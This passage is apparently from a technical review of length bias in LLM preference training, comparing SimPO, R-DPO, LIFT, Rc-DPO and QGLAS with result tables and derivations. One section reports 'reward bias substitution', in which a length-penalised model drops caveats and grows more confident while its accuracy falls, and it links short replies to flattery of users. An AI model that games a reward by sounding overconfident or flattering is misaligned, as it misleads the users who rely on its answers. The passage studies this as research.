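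*SimPO* (2024) is a variant of DPO without a reference policy. As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out, it replaces the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token:

reward = (β / |y|) × log π(y | x)

The loss also requires the chosen answer's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a margin. Averaging removes the direct effect of the number of tokens on the reward. If training raises the probability of every token by 1%, the rewards of a 120-token answer and a 330-token answer rise by the same amount.

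Going back to the raw sum of log-probabilities lowered performance more than removing any other part of the method. The model trained this way gave a higher probability per token to longer answers, and it learned poorly from pairs in which the shorter answer had won. The sum is lower for longer text, and there is no reference policy to cancel that disadvantage, so training probably has to raise the probability of each token in a long chosen answer a great deal before its total exceeds that of a short one. This could make long text more probable in general.

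Averaging does not remove a length preference from the data, though. If judges usually choose the longer answer, training still favors features of long answers, such as continuing to another point instead of stopping. Liu and colleagues instead change how DPO counts the likelihood of the longer answer, and report that answers became 10% to 40% shorter while overall performance improved.

### R-DPO with a limit in the prompt

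Yuan and colleagues object that methods such as R-DPO and *ODIN* assume there is one best length to teach, when the right length often depends on the user's situation. They tested R-DPO on Llama-2-70B with the same data as before.

| Training | Average words, limit not stated | Average words, limit stated | Answers over the limit, not stated | Violation rate, limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 211 | 216 | 60.7% | 65.8% |
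| R-DPO, α = 0.01 | 204 | 217 | 57.9% | 63.8% |
| R-DPO, α = 0.1 | 187 | 178 | 48.6% | 45.0% |

The smaller penalty made almost no difference, while the larger one lowered the violation rate from 65.8% to 45.0%. More than half of this improvement also appears when the prompt does not state the limit, because shorter default answers meet more limits by chance. Stating the limit shortened the average answer by only nine words.

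The win rate on AlpacaEval-LI rose from 4.6% to 7.7%, mainly because fewer answers lost automatically for exceeding the limit. Among answers within the limit, ordinary DPO won about 13% of comparisons and R-DPO about 14%. On the original MT-Bench questions, which contain no length limits, the average score fell from 7.45 to 6.53 out of 10. For mathematics, coding and reasoning, it fell from 5.30 to 3.53. With the smaller penalty, the overall average fell almost as far, to 6.65, although the answers were only eight words shorter, so length alone may not explain the drop. Some of the drop could also be due to chance, because there are only 80 questions.

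A penalty of 0.1 per token is extremely strong in theory. With β = 0.1, the exact solution of the training objective would divide an answer's odds by about 2.7 for every extra token. The trained model shortened its answers by a few dozen words, so training must have stopped far from that solution. Lamparth and colleagues also note that training with R-DPO's loss is not guaranteed to produce the policy that the formula describes.

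#### Tightening the limits

The researchers then multiplied every limit on AlpacaEval-LI by a factor between 0.9 and 0.1. At 0.1, nearly all the limits were below 50 words. As the factor fell, the ordinary DPO model's violation rate rose to almost 100%, and R-DPO showed a similar trend. The paper's text puts the starting rate for ordinary DPO below 50%, but its table lists 65.8% for the original limits. On MT-Bench-LI, both methods broke more than 80% of the limits once the factor was below 0.6. The same Llama-2-70B trained on preference pairs with limits stayed below 10% on AlpacaEval-LI at every factor.

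One would expect this kind of rise from a model that writes about 180 words regardless of the number in the prompt, since its answers would fit a 250-word limit but exceed a 20-word one. A stronger penalty could bring its answers below 20 words, but it would also do so for users who wanted a full explanation.

### Side effects of penalising length

A length penalty may also unintentionally change other features of the answers. Lamparth and colleagues call one such failure reward bias substitution. If a reward model favours both long answers and confident ones, a penalty on length removes only one way to get a high score, so the language model may learn to give more confident answers instead.

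Their experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Skywork-Reward-V2 and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the group's average. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and trained the model four times at each setting.

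| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Model's average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers by a sixth compared with no penalty. Accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points, while the model became slightly more confident. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, which is evidence against general damage to the model. Reinforcement learning without the penalty had neither effect. The researchers suggest that cautious phrases take up tokens and that reward models score confident wording higher, so a length penalty trains the model to drop its caveats.

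The fall in accuracy is the more serious result, because stated confidence rose by only four points. It is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52% at the strongest penalty. At the weaker penalty, the drop to 52% could be due to chance. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens, which left little room for length to grow without a penalty.

A separate analysis covered 14,375 replies by eight models to people who asked whether they had behaved badly. Replies that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so favouring short replies could encourage flattery. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned its answer when the user challenged it.

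#### Averages across prompts can hide a bias

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested the length correction that Huang and colleagues proposed. Across five reward models, it lowered the average strength of the correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. Those figures pool answers to different prompts. When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt, all four of the state-of-the-art reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. On school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction.

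Only comparisons between answers to the same prompt matter in training, and these are also the relevant comparisons for length instructions. A reward model could favour answers that are too long under a 50-word limit and too short under a 400-word minimum, while its scores showed no overall correlation with length.

The same paper proves that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that goes too far or creates a new bias. The outcome depends on the model later trained on the reward, whose answers may differ from those in the collection. Testing a correction therefore requires using the corrected reward to train a model or select its best answers, then measuring the answers' quality and at least their length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published works the paper surveyed reported everything this test requires. The test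 could easily also include how often answers break length limits stated in the prompt.

### Letting quality decide which answers to reinforce

A length penalty can also directly counteract the quality reward. In GRPO and similar methods, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Four hypothetical answers have quality rewards of 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.70. The average is 0.76, so training reinforces the first two and suppresses the last. If the last answer is short and gets a bonus of 0.10 for brevity, the average rises to 0.785. Training then reinforces the lowest-quality answer and suppresses the second-best, even though the second-best answer's reward has not changed.

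Weng and colleagues measured how often this happens with the method from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, which scales rewards down for longer answers. With graded rewards, 11.7% of advantages changed sign, compared with 0.3% when the researchers reduced the same rewards to pass or fail. Small differences in quality are common with graded rewards, so a small adjustment for length can reverse them.

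Their own method, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), rules out such reversals:

1. It calculates every advantage from the quality rewards alone.
2. It takes the answers with a positive advantage and finds their average length.
3. It adds a bonus to those that are shorter than this average, with a larger bonus for shorter answers up to a cap.
4. It reduces the bonus if the positive answers differ clearly in quality.

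An answer with a negative advantage never gets a bonus, however short it is, and a long answer with a positive advantage never gets a penalty.

At its main setting, QGLAS produced about 32% fewer tokens than the same reinforcement learning without length control. It kept 102% of the average quality gain for Qwen3-4B and 98% for GLM-4.7-Flash. Two earlier methods kept between 68% and 76% at similar lengths. Cancelling only the reversed updates in one of these methods raised its share for Qwen3-4B from 75.5% to 86.8%, so reversals explain part of the lost quality.

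These percentages are averages over three benchmarks, and most of the gain comes from creative writing. Qwen3-4B's creative writing score rose from 16.5 to 48.2 with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 50.5 with QGLAS. On IFBench, ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward model lowered the score to 26.9. QGLAS lowered it further to 26.0, and to 24.2 at its strongest setting. With the criteria-based judge as the reward, QGLAS cut length by 28% and the IFBench score stayed at about 33. Shortening answers therefore need not harm instruction following, but it did not reverse the decline caused by training with the reward model.

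The token counts also include hidden reasoning, so they do not show how much shorter the answers became for the user. On IFBench, total output fell by about half, from 2,834 tokens to 1,432. If much of the reduction was in reasoning, the model may have had less opportunity to check its answer against the instructions.

The benefit of QGLAS for length instructions would be that it cannot overrule a reward that already takes them into account. Suppose a user asks for at least 400 words and the quality reward gives a 300-word answer a negative advantage. A length penalty inside the reward might make that advantage positive, while QGLAS would leave it unchanged. But if the quality reward ignores the minimum, the 300-word answer may have a positive advantage, and QGLAS would then reinforce it further for being short.

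### Shorter answers and steerable answers

The earlier example with a 90-word and a 250-word answer also shows what a length penalty can and cannot restore. Before training, the short answer has a probability of 25% without the limit and 90% with it. The reward again favours the long answer by 0.5, and β is 0.1.

| Change to the reward | Short answer, no limit | Short answer, limit stated |
|---|---|---|
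| None | 0.2% | 6% |
| Subtract 0.5 from the long answer for every prompt | 25% | 90% |
| Subtract 1 from the long answer for every prompt | 98% | 99.9% |
| Subtract 0.5 from the long answer only when it breaks a stated limit | 0.2% | 90% |

A penalty that exactly cancels the length preference restores the control the model had before training. A larger penalty lowers the violation rate further, but the model then writes the short answer whether or not the user wants it. Stating the limit multiplies the odds of the short answer by 27 in each of the first three rows, and a penalty that depends only on length can't change that factor. Only the setup in the last row makes the model follow the limit without changing its default answer.

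R-DPO's poor results on Llama-2-70B do not show that reducing length bias never helps. That model did not respond to length limits after ordinary DPO, and there is no sign that it did before, so there may have been no length control to restore. A better test would start with a model that follows length limits, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, train it on a reward that strongly favours length until it breaks many limits, and then repeat the training with the bias removed. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Park and colleagues ran this experiment.

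A model can violate fewer length limits because it writes shorter answers by default, so comparing its answers with and without the instruction shows more clearly than a violation rate whether it follows the instruction. Stating the limit made Llama-2-70B's average answer five words longer after ordinary DPO and nine words shorter after R-DPO with the larger penalty. After training on preference pairs that included length limits, the same model wrote 220 words by default and 151 when the prompt stated the limit.

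## Training experiments: putting length limits into the preference data

The Llama-2-70B model that responded to stated length limits was trained on the same 3,200 OpenAssistant pairs as the versions that ignored the limits, plus copies of those pairs with length limits added to the prompts. Yuan and colleagues call this method Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT), or LIFT-DPO when the model is then trained with DPO.

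### How LIFT builds preference pairs

LIFT needs no new answers and no new human judgements. It puts a limit in front of an existing prompt and works out from the two word counts which answer should now win. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives these steps:

1. Set aside pairs whose answers differ by fewer than ten words.
2. Copy each remaining pair and add a limit ten words above the length of the longer answer. Both answers obey it, so the original winner still wins.
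3. Make another copy with a limit drawn at random between the two lengths. Only the shorter answer obeys it, so the shorter answer wins, even if people had ranked it lower.
4. Run DPO on the copies together with all the original pairs, so that the model also trains on prompts without limits.

The top two rows of this table show copies that LIFT might produce if people preferred a 200-word answer to a 120-word one. The other rows show the same lengths, but with people preferring the 120-word answer.

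| Answer people preferred | Limit added | Answers that obey it | Winner in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 210 words | Both | 200 words |
| 200 words | 150 words | Only the 120-word answer | 120 words |
| 120 words | 210 words | Both | 120 words |
| 120 words | 150 words | Only the 120-word answer | 120 words |

The top two rows compare the same two answers, but the 200-word answer wins under one limit and loses under the other. A model can fit both pairs only by using the number in the prompt. Training on such pairs teaches the model the penalty P from the worked example.

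#### How many pairs change order

Excluding the 223 pairs of nearly equal length leaves 2,977, each of which gives two copies with length limits, for a total of 5,954. LIFT reverses the human preference only when the chosen answer was the longer one, so there should be 1,894 reversed pairs.

The June 2024 preprint of *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* instead reports 1,083 reversed pairs, which is its count of pairs in which the chosen answer was shorter. The November 2025 EMNLP version repeats the figure in an appendix. The counts for shorter and longer chosen answers could have been swapped, in which case 1,083 would be right and people would usually have preferred the shorter answer. But the chosen answer was longer in 59.8% of the OpenAssistant pairs that Cai and colleagues used for testing, which is close to 1,894 out of 3,200 (59.2%). The 1,083 figure is therefore probably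 a mistake, and LIFT's own rule reverses 32% of the pairs with limits, not the 18% that 1,083 implies.

#### A shortcut that ignores the number

LIFT could teach a model to favour the shorter answer whenever a prompt contains a length limit, regardless of what the limit is. The shorter answer is preferred in 4,060 of the 5,954 pairs with limits, and the longer one in the other 1,894, so a model could fit 68% of these pairs this way.

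Under the Bradley-Terry model, that share corresponds to a reward advantage of log(4,060 / 1,894), or about 0.76, for the shorter answer. With β = 0.1, the exact solution would multiply the shorter answer's odds by about 2,000. A model that learned this shortcut would write very short answers whenever a prompt included a limit, whether the limit was 20 or 300. The pairs in which both answers obey the limit counteract the shortcut, because the longer answer is preferred in most of them.

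### LIFT-DPO with a limit in the prompt

Yuan and colleagues trained the same four Llama models with ordinary DPO and with LIFT-DPO. The arrows in the table run from ordinary DPO to LIFT-DPO.

| Starting model | Violation rate, AlpacaEval-LI | Average words, AlpacaEval-LI | Win rate, AlpacaEval-LI | Violation rate, MT-Bench-LI | Win rate, MT-Bench-LI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 65.8% → 7.1% | 216 → 151 | 4.6% → 13.6% | 60.8% → 10.0% | 5.0% → 11.0% |
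| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 15.1% → 2.7% | 135 → 140 | 10.4% → 14.2% | 24.2% → 6.7% | 10.8% → 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.1% → 6.1% | 202 → 153 | 5.0% → 11.1% | 50.8% → 13.8% | 7.7% → 12.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.1% → 3.1% | 143 → 161 | 25.1% → 25.6% | 21.3% → 10.8% | 20.0% → 26.3% |

All four models broke fewer limits on both tests. The two that Meta had already preference-tuned also wrote slightly longer answers under AlpacaEval-LI's limits than they did after ordinary DPO. They must have made better use of the allowed length, because a general shift towards short answers would have lowered their average length.

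The results for Llama-3-8B are similar. After LIFT-DPO, 33.9% of its answers exceeded the limits when the prompt did not state them, but only 6.1% did when it stated them. Its average length barely changed, from 158 words with no limit to 153 with one, so the model must have written less for tight limits and more for loose ones.

On AlpacaEval-LI, the higher win rates come almost entirely from fewer automatic losses. When its answers were within the limit, Llama-2-70B won about 13% of comparisons after ordinary DPO and 15% after LIFT-DPO. Llama-3-8B won about 12% after both, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct won about 27% after ordinary DPO and 26% after LIFT-DPO. LIFT-DPO therefore taught the models to keep to the limit but barely changed the quality of the answers within it.

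#### Default length and the cause of the failures

After LIFT-DPO training, Llama-2-70B's violation rate fell by almost 59 points, while its average answer without a limit grew from 211 words to 220. The training data still contained the original pairs, in which the longer answer was usually preferred. A few thousand pairs with limits were enough to teach this model to obey them without removing the preference for longer answers. This is what one would expect if most of the failures came from a lack of such pairs in training. The experiment cannot show whether the same was true of GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data are unknown.

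#### Other limits and other wording

LIFT's training limits were mostly between 50 and 300 words, yet Llama-2-70B's violation rate on MT-Bench-LI stayed below 20% when the limits were tightened. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the researchers used the length of the reference solution as the limit and shrank it by the same factors. Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes broke these limits before LIFT-DPO training but never did afterwards. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of these solutions, so a model that left out its working and got the answer wrong would still have counted as meeting the limit.

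IFEval tests whether models trained with LIFT also follow length limits that are worded differently. On its 22 prompts that set a maximum word count, Llama-3-8B's violation rate was 63.6% after ordinary DPO and 16.7% after LIFT-DPO. On 22 prompts that set a maximum number of sentences, the rate fell from 48.5% to 22.7%, although the training data contained no sentence limits. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved by about one prompt on each set.

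The researchers also applied LIFT to minimum lengths. The share of answers that were too short fell from 19.8% to 3.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval prompts, and from 30.6% to 19.4% on 36 IFEval prompts. This model seems to have been trained separately from the one trained on maximums, since their scores on ordinary prompts differ slightly.

#### Why imitation was not enough

Before DPO, the models went through supervised fine-tuning on the winning answers to prompts with length limits. After this step, Llama-2-70B exceeded the limit on 46.7% of AlpacaEval-LI prompts, and DPO lowered this to 7.1%. Llama-2-70B-Chat's rate rose from 28.2% before any of this training to 50.5% after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 2.7% after DPO.

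Imitation can therefore weaken length control even when every example obeys its limit.

### LIFT-DPO without a limit

Training a model to obey length limits wouldn't be worthwhile if it made the model answer ordinary questions badly, so the next table compares ordinary DPO with LIFT-DPO on prompts that do not state a limit. The corrected win rate is the AlpacaEval score adjusted for answer length, and the MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

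| Starting model | Win rate | Corrected win rate | MT-Bench, all questions | MT-Bench, mathematics, coding and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 8.6% → 9.9% | 13.1% → 15.4% | 7.45 → 7.54 | 5.30 → 4.77 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 12.6% → 12.9% | 23.3% → 20.5% | 7.58 → 7.45 | 5.03 → 4.70 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8% → 7.2% | 13.9% → 15.7% | 7.11 → 6.99 | 4.90 → 4.40 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.8% → 22.7% | 26.3% → 26.5% | 8.38 → 8.32 | 6.30 → 6.27 |

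Yuan and colleagues conclude that quality did not degrade, and the overall scores mostly support this. However, the main text of the 2025 version reports only the figures that rose, which are the plain win rate for Llama-2-70B-Chat and the corrected win rate for the two Llama 3 models. The preprint also reports the plain win rates that fell. Differences of two or three points on 805 prompts could easily be due to chance.

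The scores for mathematics, coding and reasoning fell for all four models, which is less reassuring. (The paper swaps Llama-3-8B's two subscores, as the overall averages show.) This score is based on only 30 questions, and the drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is negligible. Still, training that often rewards the shorter answer could plausibly cause a small loss on problems that need worked steps, and the experiment is too small to rule this out.

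### One answer under two prompts

Cai and colleagues object that a LIFT pair mixes length compliance with content quality. When a 120-word answer ranks above a better 200-word one because the limit is 150, the model has to learn that the limit outweighed the quality of the content. It may instead learn to give content too little weight.

Their alternative, the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model, keeps the answer fixed and changes the prompt. It makes two comparisons from each preference pair. With the same chosen answer of 200 words and rejected answer of 120, they could be:

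- The chosen answer should score higher as a reply to the plain request than as a reply to the same request with "150 words or less", because it breaks that limit.
- The rejected answer should score higher as a reply to the request with "150 words or less" than as a reply to the plain request, because it obeys that limit.

The worse answer doesn't beat the better one in either comparison. Minimums work the same way, using limits that the rejected answer meets but the chosen answer is too short to meet.

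#### The loss for the reward model

Write x₁ for the prompt with a limit that the chosen answer y⁺ breaks, and x₂ for the prompt with a limit that the rejected answer y⁻ obeys. Cai and colleagues train the reward model to minimise the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x₁, y⁺)) − λ × log σ(r(x₂, y⁻) − r(x, y⁻))

where λ sets the weight of the comparisons that use rejected answers. They add the ordinary preference pairs to the training data, since this loss alone never compares two different answers. The resulting reward model is Rc-RM.

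An answer's length bonus cancels out in the new comparisons, so they cannot strengthen a length bias, but they do not directly reduce one either. The ordinary pairs can still teach the bias, so whether combining the two reduces it has to be tested by experiment.

The second type of comparison, whether a 120-word answer is better for a request with a limit or without one, is an unnatural question included to block a shortcut. If the training data contained only comparisons of chosen answers, the reward model could get every comparison right by subtracting 5 points whenever the prompt included a length instruction, without using the number in the instruction. But a deduction that is the same for every answer to a prompt has no effect on the policy, which would learn nothing about the limit. When the data also include comparisons of rejected answers, a fixed deduction gets those wrong, and a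 fixed bonus gets the comparisons of chosen answers wrong.

#### Training with only one type of comparison

The researchers tested this by leaving out each type in turn. They scored the reward models on the length test described earlier, where only one of two similar answers follows the instruction, and on the quality test, where length doesn't indicate which answer is better.

| Starting model | Length test, both types | Length test, chosen answers only | Length test, rejected answers only | Quality test, both types | Quality test, chosen answers only | Quality test, rejected answers only |
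|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 86.2% | 36.2% | 45.8% | 69.6% | 55.6% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 84.6% | 44.9% | 45.5% | 71.5% | 57.7% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.5% | 32.7% | 44.9% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93.3% | 33.7% | 37.2% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 58.5% |

With one type missing, none of the models learned to follow length instructions. The paper describes these scores as close to 50%, but several are far enough below 50% that the models must have systematically picked the wrong answer. A preference for longer answers would produce this result if most of the test instructions set a maximum length.

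In a further check, the researchers began the test prompts with length limits that the chosen answers obeyed. A Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reward model trained only with comparisons of chosen answers still lowered its scores, so it had learned the predicted shortcut of reacting to the presence of a length instruction.

Even when both types are present, a reward model could fit the comparisons through a shortcut, by scoring good answers lower and bad ones higher whenever a limit appears. This would work because, in these data, the answer people preferred is always the one that breaks the limit. The shortcut is unlikely to be the main explanation for the high scores, though, because both answers in the length test are rewritten versions of the same preferred answer.

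### The DPO version and its normalising term

This is hard to turn into a DPO method because the reward in ordinary DPO includes the term β × log Z(x), which cancels only when both answers belong to the same prompt. If the answer stays fixed and the prompt changes, the difference between the two rewards still contains β × (log Z(x) − log Z(x₁)), which is impractical to compute because Z is a sum over too many possible answers.

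Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by reversing the roles of prompt and answer in the training objective. Instead of asking which answers a policy should give to a prompt, they ask which prompts it should associate with an answer. The policy π(x | y) then maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π(x | y), π₀(x | y))

By the same steps as before, the exact solution is

π(x | y) = π₀(x | y) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(y)

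The normalising term Z(y) now sums over prompts and depends only on the answer. Both sides of a comparison have the same answer, so log Z(y) cancels.

A language model does not directly give the probability of a prompt given its answer. By Bayes' theorem, π(x | y) equals π(x, y) / π(y), where π(x, y) is the joint probability of the prompt and the answer. The factor π(y) cancels for the same reason as Z(y). For a chosen answer, the loss becomes

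−log σ(β × log(π(x, y⁺) / π₀(x, y⁺)) − β × log(π(x₁, y⁺) / π₀(x₁, y⁺)))

with a matching term for the rejected answer. The researchers call this method Rc-DPO, and they again train on the ordinary pairs as well.

#### What the cancellation costs

The algebra is correct, but it solves a different problem from ordinary DPO. Users need a good π(y | x), and Z(y) returns when one converts the solution back. If training leaves the overall probability of each answer, π(y), unchanged, the odds of answer y₁ over y₂ for a prompt are

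odds before training × exp(reward gap / β) × Z(y₂) / Z(y₁)

If the reward gives an answer the same length bonus under every prompt, the last factor removes that bonus from the odds, because the bonus raises exp(r(x, y) / β) and Z(y) by the same proportion. In this idealised case, a general preference for length does not affect the trained model, but a penalty tied to a limit still does. In practice, the loss does not hold π(y) fixed, and the ordinary pairs can bring the length preference back.

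The joint probability creates another difficulty, because π(x, y) is the probability of the prompt multiplied by the probability of the answer given that prompt. DPO programs normally compute the loss from only the answer's tokens. Doing so here would drop terms that differ between the two prompts, so the loss would only approximate the one derived. Including the prompt's tokens would follow the derivation, but training could then lower the loss partly by changing the probability the model assigns to the limit sentence. The derivation does not settle which method to use, so Rc-DPO is best judged by its results.

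### Results of response-conditioned training

#### Reward models

On the length test, Rc-RM averaged 88.8% across the six main starting models, while LIFT-plus, the researchers' extension of LIFT with "or more" instructions, averaged 88.2%. The two methods teach reward models about equally well to recognise when a response breaks a length instruction.

Rc-RM's advantage is on the quality test, where Cai and colleagues report an average of 71.3%, against 58.0% for ordinary reward models and 61.6% for *ODIN*. These averages may not be fully comparable, because the methods may have been tested on different versions of the test. All six *ODIN* scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 376, but five of the six Rc-RM scores correspond to whole numbers only if the test had 312 items.

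Two other sets of results do fit a single test size. For the Qwen2.5-1.5B models, Rc-RM raised accuracy from 59.0% to 68.0% and from 58.0% to 72.1%. For three reward models trained on HH-RLHF, the gains over ordinary training were 2.6, 2.9 and 6.1 points. Rc-RM also beat *ODIN* in all five cases, but by less than two points in three of them. The improvement appears real, though its size depends heavily on the model and data.

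Rc-RM's scores also changed little when the researchers varied an answer's length but kept its meaning. LIFT-plus scores rose with length, as those of ordinary reward models did.

In the test that raised the limit in eight steps, the preferred answer was always the shorter one. The gap between the two answers' scores should grow when only the shorter answer fits the limit, then return to its original size when both fit. This happened with Rc-RM, but with LIFT-plus the gap grew and did not return to its original size, which suggests that the limit still distorted the scoring of content when both answers fit.

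After RLHF on prompts without length limits, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct gave answers averaging 597 words with the ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 336 with *ODIN*, and 277 with Rc-RM. It won 40.3% of comparisons against the starting model with the ordinary reward model, 45.0% with *ODIN*, and 49.3% with Rc-RM. Rc-RM therefore reduced the growth in length that ordinary preference data caused, although its loss contains no length penalty.

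#### Models trained with DPO

The methods differ much more in the DPO experiments. The length limits come from AlpacaEval-LI and average 180 words. GPT-4o judges each answer against one from the same model before preference tuning.

| Starting model | Training | Words, no limit | Win rate, no limit | Violation rate, limit stated | Words, limit stated | Win rate, limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
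| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary DPO | 517 | 33.5% | 94.3% | 544 | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LIFT-plus | 184 | 31.7% | 13.2% | 107 | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rc-DPO | 208 | 45.4% | 18.0% | 177 | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary DPO | 261 | 28.4% | 10.4% | 137 | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LIFT-plus | 196 | 25.7% | 0% | 24 | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rc-DPO | 228 | 44.6% | 0% | 108 | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary DPO | 436 | 46.3% | 86.4% | 424 | 35.4% |
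| Llama-3.1-8B | LIFT-plus | 158 | 40.2% | 1.3% | 7 | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rc-DPO | 202 | 58.1% | 5.5% | 119 | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ordinary DPO | 248 | 42.5% | 12.3% | 150 | 43.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LIFT-plus | 154 | 47.9% | 0% | 35 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Rc-DPO | 205 | 64.3% | 0% | 90 | 64.7% |

A response that exceeds the limit does not automatically lose here, since ordinary DPO won 34% of comparisons with Qwen2.5-7B while breaking 94% of the limits. The win rates therefore measure how the judge rated the content, not whether the responses kept to the limit.

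When the prompt set a maximum length, LIFT-plus reduced Llama-3.1-8B's answers to an average of seven words. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers were all under 100 words, and more than 90% had at most 64. Cai and colleagues call this a "short bias". When the prompt set a minimum, the LIFT-plus version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 664 words and won only 9.7% of comparisons. Whether the prompt asked for "less" or "more" strongly affected the length of the model's answers, but the number apparently had little effect.

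Rc-DPO avoided this collapse and met at least 97.5% of the minimums, with average lengths from 263 to 430 words. But it may still make responses too short when the instruction sets a maximum. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with Rc-DPO used only half the allowed length on average, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with the original LIFT-DPO used about 89% and broke 3.1% of the limits. Staying far below the limit makes violations rare, but a user who asks for at most 180 words may have wanted more than 90.

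### Does LIFT lower the quality of answers?

Cai and colleagues say that LIFT makes models follow length instructions better but lowers the quality of their responses. Yuan and colleagues report no loss of quality. The experiments differ in several ways.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method tested | LIFT | LIFT-plus |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 3,200 | About 2,300 |
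| Length instructions in training | Maximums, with minimums in a separate test | Maximums and minimums together |
| Starting models | Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Choice of final version | By win rate, with and without limits | None described |
| Judge | GPT-4, shown the request without the limit | GPT-4o, told to value concise answers |
| Opposing answer | From a strong commercial model | From the same model before preference tuning |

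The collapse under length limits happened because the answers were bad, not because the judges differed. GPT-4o was instructed to value brevity, so it should have favored seven-word answers more than GPT-4 would, but it still preferred almost none of them.

The judge's scores could, however, overstate Rc-DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO on prompts without a length limit, because ordinary DPO's answers were up to two and a half times as long. Brevity cannot explain Rc-DPO's lead over LIFT-plus, whose answers were even shorter. On those prompts, LIFT-plus scored only two to six points below ordinary DPO with three models. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it scored five points above, which contradicts the general statement that LIFT-plus lowers quality.

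The starting models are also unlikely to explain the difference, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are closely related. Under the AlpacaEval-LI limits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 161 words after LIFT, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 35 after LIFT-plus.

#### Reversed pairs or too much training

According to Cai and colleagues, the harm comes from pairs in which the limit reverses the human preference. Their four reward models averaged 57.6% accuracy on the quality test when trained on reversed pairs, 59.2% when trained on pairs whose order stayed the same, and 58.6% when trained on ordinary pairs alone. Reversal may lower accuracy by a point or two, but differences this small could be chance. The HH-RLHF results support their claim more strongly, since LIFT-plus scored about five points below ordinary training for two of three models and 0.6 points below for the other.

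They also argue that pairs in which both answers obey the limit may teach a model to ignore it, and they left such pairs out of these tests. But in the original LIFT data, these are the only pairs with a limit in which the longer answer can be preferred. If they were removed, a model could choose correctly in every remaining pair with a maximum length by always favouring the shorter answer.

The collapse more likely resulted from how training ended. Yuan and colleagues chose the final version of each model by its win rate on validation prompts. A version that wrote seven-word answers under a limit would have lost nearly all those comparisons, so this procedure would have discarded it. Cai and colleagues found that their reward models' accuracy on length instructions rose quickly, while accuracy on quality rose slowly and then fell. They report using the recommended settings for earlier methods,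 but describe no step that would have caught the same decline in the DPO models.

Mixing maximum and minimum lengths could have contributed too. The words "less" and "more" predict the winner in most pairs, so they are easier to learn from than the number. Yuan and colleagues trained on each kind of instruction separately and saw no such collapse.

Both sides claim more than the evidence supports. Training on preference pairs with length limits can badly damage answers, but LIFT shows that it does not have to. Rc-DPO was more robust than LIFT-plus in the one direct comparison available. Neither group compared Rc-DPO with the original LIFT using the same model, judge and method of choosing the final version. It is therefore unclear whether comparing one answer under two prompts, as Rc-DPO does, is better than a carefully stopped run of LIFT.

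### How far the results carry

Both methods start from only a few thousand human comparisons, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may already have been trained on many length instructions, in which case they would gain less from these methods. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved from 7.1% to 3.1%, far less than the base models did.

The training prompts also state the length limit in almost the same sentence every time, placed before the request. Results on IFEval give some evidence that LIFT works with other wording, but Cai and colleagues tested Rc-DPO only on the sentences it had trained on. Neither group tested a limit that appears in the middle of a long prompt or applies to a whole conversation.

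Neither method trains or tests models on exact length targets. The Rc-DPO models that never broke a limit stayed well within it, so their success does not show that they can count words accurately.

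## Tests of ability: whether models can count their own words

A model can obey a maximum length by stopping early, so a low violation rate is weak evidence that it can count. To find out, researchers have asked models how long a text is, trained them to count, searched their internal activations for a word count, and given them a running count from a program.

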